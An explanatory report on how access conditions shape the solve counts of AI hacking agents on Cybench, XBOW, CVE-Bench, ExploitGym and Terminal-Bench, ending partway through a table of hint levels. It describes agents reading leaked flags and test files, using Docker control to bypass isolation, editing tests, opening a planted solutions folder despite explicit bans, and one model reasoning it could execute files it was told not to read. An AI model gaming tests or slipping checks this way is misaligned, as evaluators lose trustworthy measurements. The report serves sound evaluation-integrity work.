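# How access conditions change the solve counts of AI cybersecurity agents

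## What a solve count is and how the test behind it is built

An AI cybersecurity agent is a language model connected to a program, called the scaffold, that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output and choose its next step. The scaffold supplies the tools, the memory and the loop of actions. To measure how well such agents can break into computer systems, researchers give them a benchmark, which is a fixed set of security challenges, and count how many they solve. Most papers report this solve count as a percentage. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this type, lists policymakers and model developers among those who want such numbers, because an agent that can find and exploit weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders.

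A solve count depends on the agent's skill and on its access condition, which is everything the agent could reach during the test. An agent that can read a program's source code has an easier job than one that can only send the program requests over a network. An agent that can open the file with the answers needs almost no skill. Two agents with equal solve counts under different access conditions may therefore differ greatly in skill.

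Most of the challenges come from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs) or imitate them. In a CTF, human teams attack deliberately vulnerable programs. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, where players should be able to reach it only by breaking in, and a team scores by submitting it. This format suits automated testing because a computer can check the submitted string, so no expert has to judge whether the break-in succeeded.

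### Hosts, containers and the Docker service

The target is the vulnerable program or machine that the agent attacks. The agent sandbox is where the agent runs its commands. Both usually run on one physical or rented computer, called the host, and researchers keep them apart by putting each in its own container or virtual machine.

Docker's *What is a container?* describes a container as an ordinary process that runs in isolation. It has its own files and its own view of the network and of running programs, and the operator can cap its memory and processor use. All containers on a machine share that machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and boots its own kernel. It starts more slowly than a container but is more strongly isolated.

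Many of these benchmarks run on Docker, which is container software. A background service on the host, called the daemon, builds and runs the containers. By default the daemon needs root privileges (unrestricted administrator rights over the host), and it can give a container access to any directory on the host. Docker therefore warns in its security documentation that only trusted users should control the daemon. Isolation keeps a process in one container out of the others, but anyone who controls the daemon can get around it by accessing the host's files and, through them, the target's.

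### One run from start to score

*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a review of benchmark designs, divides a cybersecurity test into four parts: a target, the inputs the agent receives, its tools, and a grader. The harness is the program that starts these parts, runs the agent, and enforces the limits. A Cybench task called MOTP shows how they work together.

The target in MOTP is a small website whose login page asks for a user name, a password and three one-time codes. The harness starts the website in its own container, which also holds the flag. It then starts a second container, the agent sandbox, with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The agent can send requests to the website over a shared Docker network but cannot open the server's files. It also gets a copy of the site's source code, with a dummy string in place of the real flag.

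Next the harness sends the model a prompt with the target's address, a list of the files and the format of the flag. The Cybench prompt also included the line "you have access to the host machine fully", although the model's commands ran inside the Kali container. Then, in a loop, the model writes one command, the harness executes it in the sandbox, and the output goes into the agent's memory, which holds the prompt and the last three exchanges. A successful agent notices that the source code reveals the administrator's password, finds a mistake in how the site checks the one-time codes, and uses both to log in and read the flag.

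Zhang and colleagues allowed fifteen rounds of this loop and capped the amount of text going into and out of the model. The agent could submit only one answer. The evaluator compared the submitted string with the stored one and scored a match as 1 and anything else as 0. It also scanned the output of the agent's commands for the flag, since a string that unique should appear only after a successful attack. The solve count is the sum of these scores over all tasks.

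Other research groups follow the same sequence but isolate the machines more strictly. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) run the attacking machine and the target as separate virtual machines on a private network. They avoid containers because containers share a kernel. Each run begins from a clean snapshot, a saved state of the attacking machine. When the run ends, they store the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and results, then restore the snapshot and reset the target. Otherwise, the next agent could find a password or a half-finished script left over from an earlier attempt.

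Flags also vary in how secure they are. Cybench reuses flags from past competitions, and its paper prints the one for MOTP in full, so a model's training data could in principle have included such a flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on real software, has each target environment generate its own flag. This keeps the flag out of the training data, though someone else's solution to the task might still be there.

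### What the grader checks

Most benchmarks grade the outcome and leave the method open, as *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* notes, because exploitation is open-ended and nobody can list every legitimate attack in advance. This is sensible, but when a grader only matches strings, a solve shows that the flag was submitted, not how the agent got it. Only the environment's design or the transcript can show whether the agent attacked the website, opened a stray file or copied a published solution.

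ExploitGym calls flag capture "necessary but not sufficient" for success and adds a second stage, in which another AI agent reads the transcript and decides whether the attack used the intended vulnerability. An attempt does not count if it reached the flag through an easier, unrelated weakness or by reproducing a known public exploit.

The gap between the two stages can be large. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold of cooperating agents on parts of ExploitGym. With one model, the scaffold captured 110 flags in 225 tasks, 79 of them through the intended vulnerability. With a newer model, it captured 197 flags in 485 tasks, 157 of them through the intended vulnerability. About 28% of the first model's flags and 20% of the second's therefore came by another route. These were still break-ins, so 110 is a fair count of the first model's break-ins, but it overstates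 the number of set problems solved by 31. Of the 71 off-target captures across both models, 70 were in ordinary application programs, which the paper says offer many other weaknesses to stumble on. Security experts on the team picked the tasks, so these proportions may not hold for the whole benchmark.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and concludes more generally that yes-or-no success measures cannot distinguish genuine capability from a good fit to the benchmark. That seems right for the score alone, but readers can recover much of the distinction if they also know the access condition and have a saved transcript.

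### One challenge, five positions

Suppose a gardening club runs a website where members keep private notes, and the flag is in the administrator's notes. The site's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so a suitably written search brings up other people's notes. The task's author intends the agent to find and use this flaw. The harness generates a new flag for each run.

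In the first position, the agent has network access only to the target. It sees the same pages as any visitor, which makes this a black-box test. To get the flag, it has to explore the site, suspect that the search box is vulnerable, work out how the database responds, and write a request that exploits it. A solve here is good evidence of all those skills. If the agent instead used a second vulnerability that the site's author overlooked, it would still have found that vulnerability and broken into the site from outside.

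If the agent also gets the source code, the exercise becomes a white-box test, and the agent can read the faulty line directly. A solve then shows that the agent can recognise a flaw in code and build a working attack on it, but not that it would have found the flaw from outside. White-box testing is just as legitimate as black-box testing, since companies have the source when they check their own software, and so does anyone who attacks an open-source product. But the two are different tasks, and each has its own solve count.

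Suppose next that somebody has left a file containing the real flag, such as a settings file, in the agent's sandbox. The agent could read it with one command. It might still attack the search box and never open the file, but the solve would look the same in the score table. A solve would therefore guarantee only that the agent can look through a directory. Cybench avoids this problem by putting a dummy flag in the local files, a small precaution on which the test depends heavily.

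An agent with Docker control can get the flag even when the sandbox contains no answer files, because it can use the Docker service to read the target container's contents directly, without going through the website. A solve then shows that the agent understands containers and noticed that it could control them. This may matter more as a warning about the agent's behaviour than the intended attack would have, but it doesn't measure web hacking, because the agent didn't use the search box.

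A useful check in all these cases is whether the agent would still get the flag if the author repaired the search box. In the first two positions, it would need another vulnerability in the site. An agent with an answer file or control of Docker would still get the flag, so it could solve the challenge without any ability to attack websites.

When an agent has open internet access, how much a solve proves depends on what was online about the task and whether the agent looked for it. The agent can look up the manual for the club's database software, as a human tester would. If the challenge comes from an old competition, it may also find a write-up, a step-by-step solution posted by an earlier player. The write-up may contain the answer itself if the flag is fixed. If the flag is freshly generated, the agent still has to carry out the attack, so a solve shows at least that it can follow and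 adapt instructions. Zhang and colleagues permitted network access and reported that they saw no leaked answers in any run. Al-Kaswan and colleagues removed direct references to the flag and to known write-ups from their agents' search results.

### The benchmarks and where their scores stand

Cybench has 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Sixteen are about cryptography and eight are about websites; the rest cover reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous puzzles. Each task's difficulty is rated by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In the 2024 paper, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance, and no model solved a task that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes.

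Those results are now out of date. The *DoGNAVY-Exploit* paper collects published scores that range from 92.9% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, on all 40 tasks, to 100% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on 35 of them. The set-ups differed as well as the task selections. In the paper's own runs, GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved between 33 and 39 of the 40 tasks, depending on the scaffold. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the leading agents are now two or three tasks apart. A shortcut, meaning a route to the flag that the task was not meant to permit, could change their order if it worked on only a couple of tasks.

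The XBOW benchmark is larger and narrower, with 104 tasks that all concern websites. XBOW, a security company, commissioned them from outside penetration-testing firms, which look for weaknesses in clients' systems by attacking them with permission. An agent solves a task by capturing a flag (de Moor, 2024, *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*). *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) reports that the firms received a list of the types of flaw to cover and designed everything else themselves. Waisman also reports that XBOW's own system solved 85% of the tasks, which he equates with what an experienced human tester could manage in a week, but this is a company's result on a benchmark it paid for. At the time, he could guarantee that no model had seen the tasks in training. XBOW then published them with a marker string that lets developers filter them out of training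 data, so the guarantee now depends on each developer's filtering.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) uses 40 known flaws in real web applications, all with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that numbers such flaws.) The agent either receives a description of the flaw, in the "one-day" setting, or has to find it unaided, in the "zero-day" setting. In the original design, the grader checks the target for any of eight kinds of damage, such as an altered database or an unauthorised administrator login, so a solve need not involve a flag. *CyberEvolver* (2026) records that version 2.1.0 replaced arbitrary file upload with remote code execution as one of the criteria. The first agents solved at most 10% in the zero-day setting. The *DoGNAVY-Exploit* paper lists 93.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 34 of the tasks, and reports 39 out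 of 40 for its own system.

ExploitGym is the hardest of the four. It launched with 898 tasks: 520 on application programs, 185 on V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 on the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and has to develop it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. At launch, with two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Later published results cover 869 tasks with six hours each, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 293. Some of that rise comes from the longer limit, since Mythos Preview went from 157 to 204 when it had six hours. The leading entry still leaves about two thirds of the tasks unsolved, so ExploitGym can show differences between strong agents that score almost the same on Cybench.

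## Access to the test machinery: host shell, Docker control and answer files

In the gardening-club example, an agent with an answer file or Docker control could get the flag without attacking the website. Both routes use the test machinery, meaning the host, the harness and the files that researchers use to run and grade the test. Because researchers have to plant the flag, start the target and know the right answer, the host usually holds everything an agent would need to score without hacking anything. How much a solve proves about an agent's hacking ability therefore depends on how well the researchers kept the agent away from this machinery.

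### Why whoever runs a container can read the flag

Container isolation stops a process inside a container from accessing the rest of the host, but it doesn't stop the host's administrator from accessing the container, because the container's files sit on the host's disk and its programs run on the host's kernel. Administrators rely on this access to make backups and repair broken services. In a hacking test, the flag is a file, a database entry or a setting inside the target, so anyone with the same access can read it.

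A host shell, which is a command line on the host itself, does not always give the agent those powers. With an ordinary account, the agent can open only the files that the account has permission to read. If the account can also send commands to Docker, the agent can use the daemon's root privileges. Programs send these commands through the Docker socket, a connection point that appears as a special file on the host. Developers sometimes make the socket available inside a container so that software there can start other containers. Anything running in that container can then control the host.

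*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, requires the model to get its own software built and running in a container. A service on the host carries out the model's build instructions, so the model never communicates with Docker directly. The model can only check that the service is working, submit software, deploy it, and check the deployment's progress. Giving the model access to the Docker socket would have been simpler, but it would have given the model "root-equivalent control of the host", including every other container in the run. A hacking test could use a similar service to let an agent restart a target that it has crashed.

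An agent often needs root privileges inside the sandbox to install tools, and in a well-isolated container those privileges don't extend to the host. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) is a guideline for people who write tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of general computer work done on the command line. It acknowledges that root makes cheating easier but still favours unrestricted access inside the environment, because fighting with permissions makes a task hard in an uninteresting way. That seems reasonable as long as the answers are kept outside that environment. The phrase "the agent had root" is ambiguous unless researchers specify which machine or container it had root on.

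### Three levels of access

Access to the test machinery can be divided into three levels: an isolated sandbox, read access to some host files, and administrative control. These levels describe what an agent could reach, which may be much more than it used.

In an isolated sandbox, the agent runs its commands in a container or virtual machine that holds no secrets about the task. *CrackMeBench* (2026), a reverse engineering benchmark, uses this setup. The agent has to work out what input a compiled program will accept. Calls to the language model run on the host, while the agent's commands run in a container with the network switched off. The agent gets a read-only folder with the program and the public handouts, a scratch folder, and a set of tools. The valid passwords, the task's source code and the host's logs stay outside the container. The host also checks submitted answers there, against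 untouched copies of the task files, so the agent cannot read the answer or tamper with the check.

Tests that target a website need a network connection to it, but the same principle applies. If the flag is new for each run and the isolation holds, a solve at this level shows that the agent got the flag through the services the target exposes. It doesn't show which weakness the agent used, so ExploitGym has a second grading stage.

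A sandbox that a paper calls isolated was designed to be isolated, but a capable hacking agent might still find a hole in it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) cites reports of frontier models that exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in their own test environments. One is OpenAI's account of a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

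When an agent can read some host files, the meaning of a solve depends on which files they are. A solve is still good evidence of white-box skill if the agent could read the target's source code, but it is almost no evidence of skill if the agent could read a file containing the flag. Many files fall between these cases, such as logs from earlier attempts, scripts that check the answer, or notes by the task's author. Even a file's name can reveal information. In AppSci-Bench, which includes a simulated customer, the model can read its own log files, but the benchmark shares them individually because another log in the same folder has a name that would reveal the simulation. To interpret a solve at this level of access, a reader needs a list of the files the agent could read and a transcript showing which ones it opened.

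Administrative control lets the agent change things as well as read them. It could weaken the target, extend its time limit or edit the grader's files, so a solve shows only that the grader marked the task as solved. A transcript of a genuine attack on the website would still be good evidence of hacking skill, but the agent could have altered the transcript too if the harness stores it on the same host. Researchers who want to rely on transcripts need to keep a copy on a machine that the agent can't reach. Otherwise, the most they can say is that the solve count includes every task where the agent succeeded by any means.

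### The Cybench flags in a configuration file

Answer files usually end up within agents' reach by accident. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described an example in November 2025. Its staff had built a tool that uses a language model to search the logs of past agent tests for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases. They learned that agents had found a Cybench solution string in a task's configuration file, accidentally left readable in the environment.

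CAISI calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent solves a task with information the tester didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. The account doesn't give the number of affected runs or the effect on any score, so readers can't use it to correct a published solve count. If the file exposed the answer to one task, as CAISI's wording suggests, the leak could add at most one task to a solve count. That still matters when the leading agents are only two or three tasks apart.

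Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) also found a similar metadata file, containing the flags, in their own version of the benchmark. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, they compared five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks, using the same language model in each. They made the file unreadable before any scaffold started and separately gave the harness the command that starts the target, which was all it needed from the file.

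Cybench put dummy flags in the files it gave to agents, so the original design accounted for the danger. But the benchmark's flags are fixed, and every harness needs a stored list of correct answers. Each team that adapts Cybench to its own software must decide where to store that list, and the dummy flags in the original design don't protect it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took a second measure that could cause the opposite error, by making solvable tasks impossible. To stop agents from finding stray copies of the flag, their harness deleted well-known flag files from the running target, then searched the rest of its file system for the flag and removed any matches. However, many CTF attacks are supposed to end with the agent reading a flag file on the target. Such an attack might still work if the program loaded the flag into memory when it started, but otherwise a correct attack could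 find nothing. The team selected the 33 tasks because they passed an automated end-to-end check, which would catch the problem if the check ran after the deletion. The best single scaffolds solved 15 tasks, but that count alone doesn't show whether any of the other 18 had become impossible.

In their description, each scaffold had its own container and files, but the containers used the host's network directly. Readers therefore need more detail than "ran in Docker", because a container can be well separated from the host's files but poorly separated from its network.

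### Test files and stored answers on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench includes tasks such as configuring a web server, repairing a damaged database and training a small model. Although it isn't a hacking benchmark, it is relevant here because its agents also work in containers and its maintainers have published an unusually frank list of what went wrong.

The answer files in Terminal-Bench are mostly tests, which are scripts that check the agent's work at the end. A test often contains the expected result, so an agent that reads it can produce that result without doing the work. According to the guideline for task authors, an agent can generally read anything built into its environment from the start. Terminal-Bench therefore copies the tests into the environment just before they run.

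A scaffold called Pilot, from the company QuantFlow, undid this precaution by uploading each task's tests folder as part of its own set-up, according to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*. QuantFlow said this was an accident, left over from adapting its internal testing code for the official submission. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit. A search found no corrected score, and the top five entries on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 of the benchmark belong to other scaffolds.

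The case matters for hacking tests because the benchmark's own isolation was sound. A description of the official environment would correctly have listed no answer files, but the scaffold then added them. Anyone checking an access condition has to inspect what the scaffold adds to the sandbox as well as what the benchmark puts there.

Another entry, OB-1 from OpenBlock, carried encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file, so hiding the host wouldn't have helped. The maintainers removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. A third scaffold, ForgeCode, starts each task by writing itself an instruction file, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file.

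Terminal-Bench treats these cases differently depending on who was responsible. It calls it "cheating" when a submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks, and "reward hacking" when a model exploits a loophole on its own. It removes the whole entry for cheating and sets the score for that attempt to zero for reward hacking, as happened to ForgeCode. The distinction is fair to competitors, but it doesn't change what a solve proves, because an agent that reads a test file has the same advantage whether its developer put the file there on purpose, left it there by mistake or had nothing to do with it.

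Setting an attempt to zero can also make the corrected count too low, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if the answer hadn't been available. With ForgeCode, this affects only the attempts where the agent fetched a solution, but with Pilot the tests were present in every task, and even a careful reading of every transcript couldn't establish what the agent would have done without them. The only good remedy is to rerun the tasks. Terminal-Bench now requires competitors to do this when the agent's environment changes. If only the grader changes, the maintainers can regrade the stored results.

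These cases are unlikely to be isolated. An audit of five public terminal benchmarks, cited in the guideline for task authors, found a demonstrable shortcut in more than 15% of the tasks. Some shortcuts only required faking output, and others involved replacing parts of the system's software.

### How often agents open an answer within reach

An available answer inflates a solve count only if agents use it. To measure how often they do, Roth and colleagues planted a folder called "admin" in the agent's environment for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The folder contained the reference solution and the tests. Monitoring software recorded every time an agent opened or changed one of the planted files, so nobody had to judge this from a transcript.

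They then ran five models on every task under five conditions. In one condition the agent got only the ordinary task description. In the other four it also got a warning, ranging from a vague remark that the environment might contain a vulnerability to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed at least one planted file.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Warning of a leak | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the folder |
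|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Without a warning, every model opened the files in more than a fifth of its runs. Calling all of this cheating would be harsh. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's readme file as a sign that agents should stay out, but the text they print only explains what the solutions and tests are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. Opening the files still makes the test result invalid, whether or not it counts as cheating.

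Specific warnings worked well for four of the five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the files in 14 of 86 runs after an explicit ban. In one run under the ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could execute the files because the instruction prohibited only reading them. Small differences in the table don't mean much, since each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, and the gap between 3.4% and 4.5% for GLM-5.2 is a single run. Testers can give a specific warning only if they know about the leak, and if they know about it, they could simply remove the file.

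The true rate of shortcuts may be higher, since the monitoring covered only the planted files. The rate may also differ on hacking tasks, because an agent told to find a hidden string through any weakness has more reason to open a suspicious folder than one told to configure a web server. This second point is a guess, as the experiment contained few security tasks.

The figures also don't show how many extra tasks the agents solved. Suppose an agent would solve 70 of 100 tasks without seeing any answers, and it opens the answer in 30. If it opens answers at random, about nine of them will be for tasks it would have failed, and its count could rise to about 79. If it opens them only when it is stuck, its count could reach 100. Roth and colleagues found more access on harder tasks, which suggests the larger effect. They also found that half of the first accesses happened in the first quarter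 of a run, which means many agents opened the files while looking around and not as a last resort.

A search found no study that ran the same agent on the same hacking tasks with and without host or Docker access, keeping the model, scaffold and budget fixed. There is good reason to think that such access can raise a solve count, and good evidence that agents use answers they come across, but no measured figure for how many solves a host shell or Docker control adds.

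CAISI's logs contain some evidence that separation works. On Cybench and CVE-Bench, agents sometimes edited their local copy of the target's source code to make it easier to attack, presumably hoping to change the real target. This never succeeded, because the real target ran a separate copy elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, agents tried to alter the tests, but failed because the harness restores the tests before grading.

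### The isolation in *Baselines Before Architecture*

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tested ordinary coding agents on the 104 XBOW tasks to measure how much specialised hacking scaffolds add. Separating the agents from the test machinery was particularly important because a coding agent normally has access to its user's files and command line, which could expose nearly everything on a machine running the targets. Their best configuration solved 96 tasks in each of two passes, but how to interpret that result depends heavily on whether the agents had to attack the websites to achieve it.

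For each attempt, the harness builds or starts the target and plants a fresh random flag. As in ExploitGym, this makes an old flag useless to the agent, wherever it came from. Narisetty and Kore (2026) use the same method for their own XBOW agent in *Mako*, where a guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being correct, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38.

Narisetty and Kore conclude that fresh flags, combined with a search for the flag in the target's real responses, make fabricated or memorised results impossible. That is right for memorised flags but not for memorised attacks, and Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that random flags don't rule out prior knowledge of how the challenges are built. A random flag also doesn't protect against a leak. If the harness writes the new flag to a file that the agent can read, that file contains the same flag as the target. The calculated probability of guessing the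 flag doesn't account for such leaks.

The harness next starts the coding agent in a random working directory. Dhakal and colleagues don't explain why, but this probably has modest benefits. The directory's name doesn't reveal which challenge the agent faces, and the agent can't rely on a known path to find notes left by an earlier agent. A random directory wouldn't stop the agent from searching elsewhere on the machine.

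The harness uses bubblewrap, a Linux program that starts another program with a restricted view of the computer, to hide the host and the Docker socket from the agent. Hiding the host blocks access to the configuration files, build files and logs that might contain a flag. It also keeps the test black-box, because the build files include the target's source code. Hiding the socket stops the agent from controlling Docker, which would let it read the target from the inside. This isolation does more than any other step to ensure that a solve required an attack. It has to hold against an agent that shares the host's kernel, whereas Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose virtual machines to avoid sharing one.

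The agent then gets the target's web address and has to send requests over HTTP, the standard protocol for websites, like any outside visitor. It could still exploit an unintended vulnerability or find a flag exposed by mistake, but these would be faults in the target that a real attacker could also use.

Finally, the harness records the agent's commands, output and files, and marks the task as solved only if the transcript contains a string whose hash matches that of the planted flag. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and in practice two different texts won't share one. The agent therefore can't score by claiming success or by submitting something that only looks like a flag. However, the check doesn't show where the agent got the flag, so it relies on the jail to keep stray copies out of reach.

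The evidence is weakest on network access. Dhakal and colleagues state that their jail blocks access to the host and Docker, but that the released summary data are not enough to check every network destination the agents tried to reach. The jail must have had some outside connection, because the coding agents ran inside it and used models hosted by OpenAI. CrackMeBench doesn't need such a connection because it makes its model calls from the host, so it can switch off the container's network completely. XBOW's tasks are public, and an agent with a wider connection than intended could have looked up a target's source code.

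Outsiders have limited evidence to settle the question. The team released its harness, its prompts and a table of all 1,456 attempts, but only two transcripts, with the flags blacked out. It had a sensible reason for withholding the full logs, which would have given readers a collection of working attacks. A list of the addresses each agent contacted, recorded outside the jail, would answer most of the question without revealing any attack techniques.

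## Source code, vulnerability descriptions and hints

Testers deliberately give agents information such as the target's source code, a short description of the flaw, or even an input that already crashes the program. Using this help is part of the task, unlike reading a flag left in a stray file by mistake, but it can double a solve count or more. Papers often describe the help only with a label such as "zero-day", which covers very different amounts of it.

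### The information ladder

The kinds of help can be roughly ranked by how much information they give the agent. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects, has four levels, from Level 0 with the least information to Level 3 with the most. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels for attacks on websites and simulated company networks. ExploitBench, reviewed in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, covers 41 flaws in V8 and supplies the patch for each.

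| What the agent gets | Real situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The target's address | An outsider attacks a private web service | Liu and colleagues, Level 0 |
| Source code | Someone looks for an unknown flaw in open-source software or in their own product | *CyberGym*, Level 0 |
| A description of the flaw | An attacker or defender works from a public advisory | *CyberGym*, Level 1 |
| The patch, meaning the code change that fixes the flaw | An attacker studies a new fix while many systems still run the old version | ExploitBench |
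| A crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed | A developer works from a detailed bug report | *CyberGym*, Level 2 |
| A proof of concept, meaning an input that triggers the flaw | A vendor or attacker finds out whether a known crash can become a takeover | ExploitGym |

The order is only approximate. CyberGym, for example, gives the crash trace at Level 2 and adds the patch at Level 3. A test can also skip a step by describing a website's flaw without providing the site's code. Readers therefore need to know whether the agent had the source code and what information it was given about the flaw.

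The amount of information an agent gets also doesn't predict its score unless the tasks and the goal stay the same. In CyberGym the goal is to produce a proof of concept, so providing one would complete the task. ExploitGym provides one and requires a full attack, which is much harder. Claude Mythos Preview achieved this on 38 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks, with V8's protections switched off. On ExploitBench it got no proof of concept and had to break through V8's sandbox, yet it ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. The choice of flaws probably explains much of this difference. Google had offered a bounty for a working exploit of each ExploitBench flaw, whereas Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some ExploitGym flaws may be impossible to exploit.

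### What "zero-day" and "one-day" leave open

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. A one-day is a flaw that has become public, usually with a patch, while many people still run the vulnerable version. In benchmarks, "zero-day" mostly means that the testers withheld the description of the flaw, whether or not the agent could read the code. In the zero-day setting of *CVE-Bench*, the agent has to infer the flaw by interacting with a running web application. CyberGym's Level 0 also imitates the search for unknown flaws, but the agent has the program's entire source code. *CyberEvolver* lists OpenAI's CVE-Bench result for GPT-5.3-Codex as both zero-day and without source code.

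The meaning of "one-day" also varies between papers. In CVE-Bench, it means that the agent gets a high-level description of the flaw. CyberGym uses the term for Level 3, where the agent gets the description, the crash trace, the patch and the repaired code. Liu and colleagues use "near one-day" for the website setting that gives the agent the most information, which is the vulnerable page's address and the type of flaw.

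### How much a description adds

The best-known early result comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 published flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) with the CVE description and 1 (7%) without it. Without the description, it identified the right flaw in a third of cases when given five attempts, but exploited only one of the flaws it found. The description therefore probably helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them.

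A year later, CVE-Bench showed hardly any difference between runs with and without a vulnerability description. It tested three scaffolds, using GPT-4o, on 40 vulnerabilities. *CyberEvolver* lists the best results as 8% and 10% without a description, and 7% and 12.5% with one. The lower figure in each pair must be an average over repeated attempts, since 8% of 40 is 3.2 tasks. The higher figures correspond to four and five tasks, so the description added at most one task, and the average fell.

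*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that too little exploration caused 67.5% to 80% of failures when agents had no vulnerability description, and 37.5% to 55% when they had one. The description helped agents find the flaw, but most of them then failed to exploit it.

An agent without a vulnerability description has to find the flaw and then exploit it, so its success rate is roughly the chance of finding the flaw times the chance of exploiting it once found. If a description only removes the need to search, dividing the success rate without a description by the rate with one estimates how often the agent finds the flaw unaided. For GPT-4 in 2024, the estimate is 1 in 13, or about 8%, far below the one-third that Fang and colleagues observed.

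The estimate is too low when the description also helps the agent exploit the flaw, as it probably did there. It is too high if flaws that are easy to find are also easy to exploit. Still, the calculation shows that the value of a description depends on how strong the agent is. A weak agent gains little because it can't exploit the flaw anyway, and a very strong one because it would have found the flaw without the description.

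CyberGym reports a larger experiment that kept the model, scaffold and tasks fixed. It tested GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, a general coding scaffold, and provided the source code at every level. The agent reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at Level 0, which gave no description, and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at Level 1, which added one. The crash trace and patch, added at Levels 2 and 3, raised the rate much further.

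The description helps because the agent would otherwise have to search much more code. The median project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code, while the median description is 24 words long. In one case, the description named the faulty function and the malformed data that would trigger the flaw. The agent searched for those words, found the function and a sample file in the right format, and altered the file until the program crashed.

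However, CyberGym's descriptions may be more helpful than a typical public advisory. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the message the developers attached to each patch, and the team dropped flaws whose messages lacked enough detail about the location and cause. An attacker with only a vague advisory might do worse than 9.4%.

The 3.5% Level 0 score measures how often the agent rediscovers a specific flaw, so it understates how well agents find flaws in general. An input counts only if it crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. An agent that finds a different, genuine flaw will usually crash both versions and get no credit. Across the CyberGym experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed patched versions, and these led the team to nine previously unknown flaws. When the team later ran agents on the current versions of 431 projects, without requiring any particular flaw,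 GPT-4.1 found 7 unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22.

Even without a description, the model may also know about an old flaw from its training data. On the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced 8 with a description and 5 without. The gap is narrower than on the whole benchmark, but the numbers are too small to show why. In its own check, CyberGym gave four models descriptions of flaws from before and after their training cutoffs and found no statistically significant difference in success. With only 88 to 142 newer flaws per model, that check could have missed a moderate effect.

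Newer models score much higher at Level 1. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 was the best single model when CyberGym launched, with 17.9%, and that Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026. It also reports that several companies now claim more than 90%, but it doesn't verify those claims, and depthfirst has evaluations of its own. According to the post, most companies still publish only Level 1 results. Models have clearly become much better at triggering a flaw that someone has described to them, but without Level 0 scores for the same models, it is much less clear how often they would find those flaws without help.

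### Hints about pages, flaw types and networks

Liu and colleagues more recently tested six combinations of model and scaffold. On the website tasks, the agents looked for 110 flaws in 15 web applications. At Level 0 they got only the site's address, at Level 1 also the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and at Level 2 also the type of each flaw. On the network tasks, the agents had to break into one machine and spread to others. They got only the entry point at Level 0, then a map of the network at Level 1, then details of the weaknesses at Level 2. The budget was the same at every level. The table gives the average success rate over three attempts.

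| Model | Website: address only | Plus vulnerable pages | Plus flaw types | Network: entry point only | Plus network map | Plus weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
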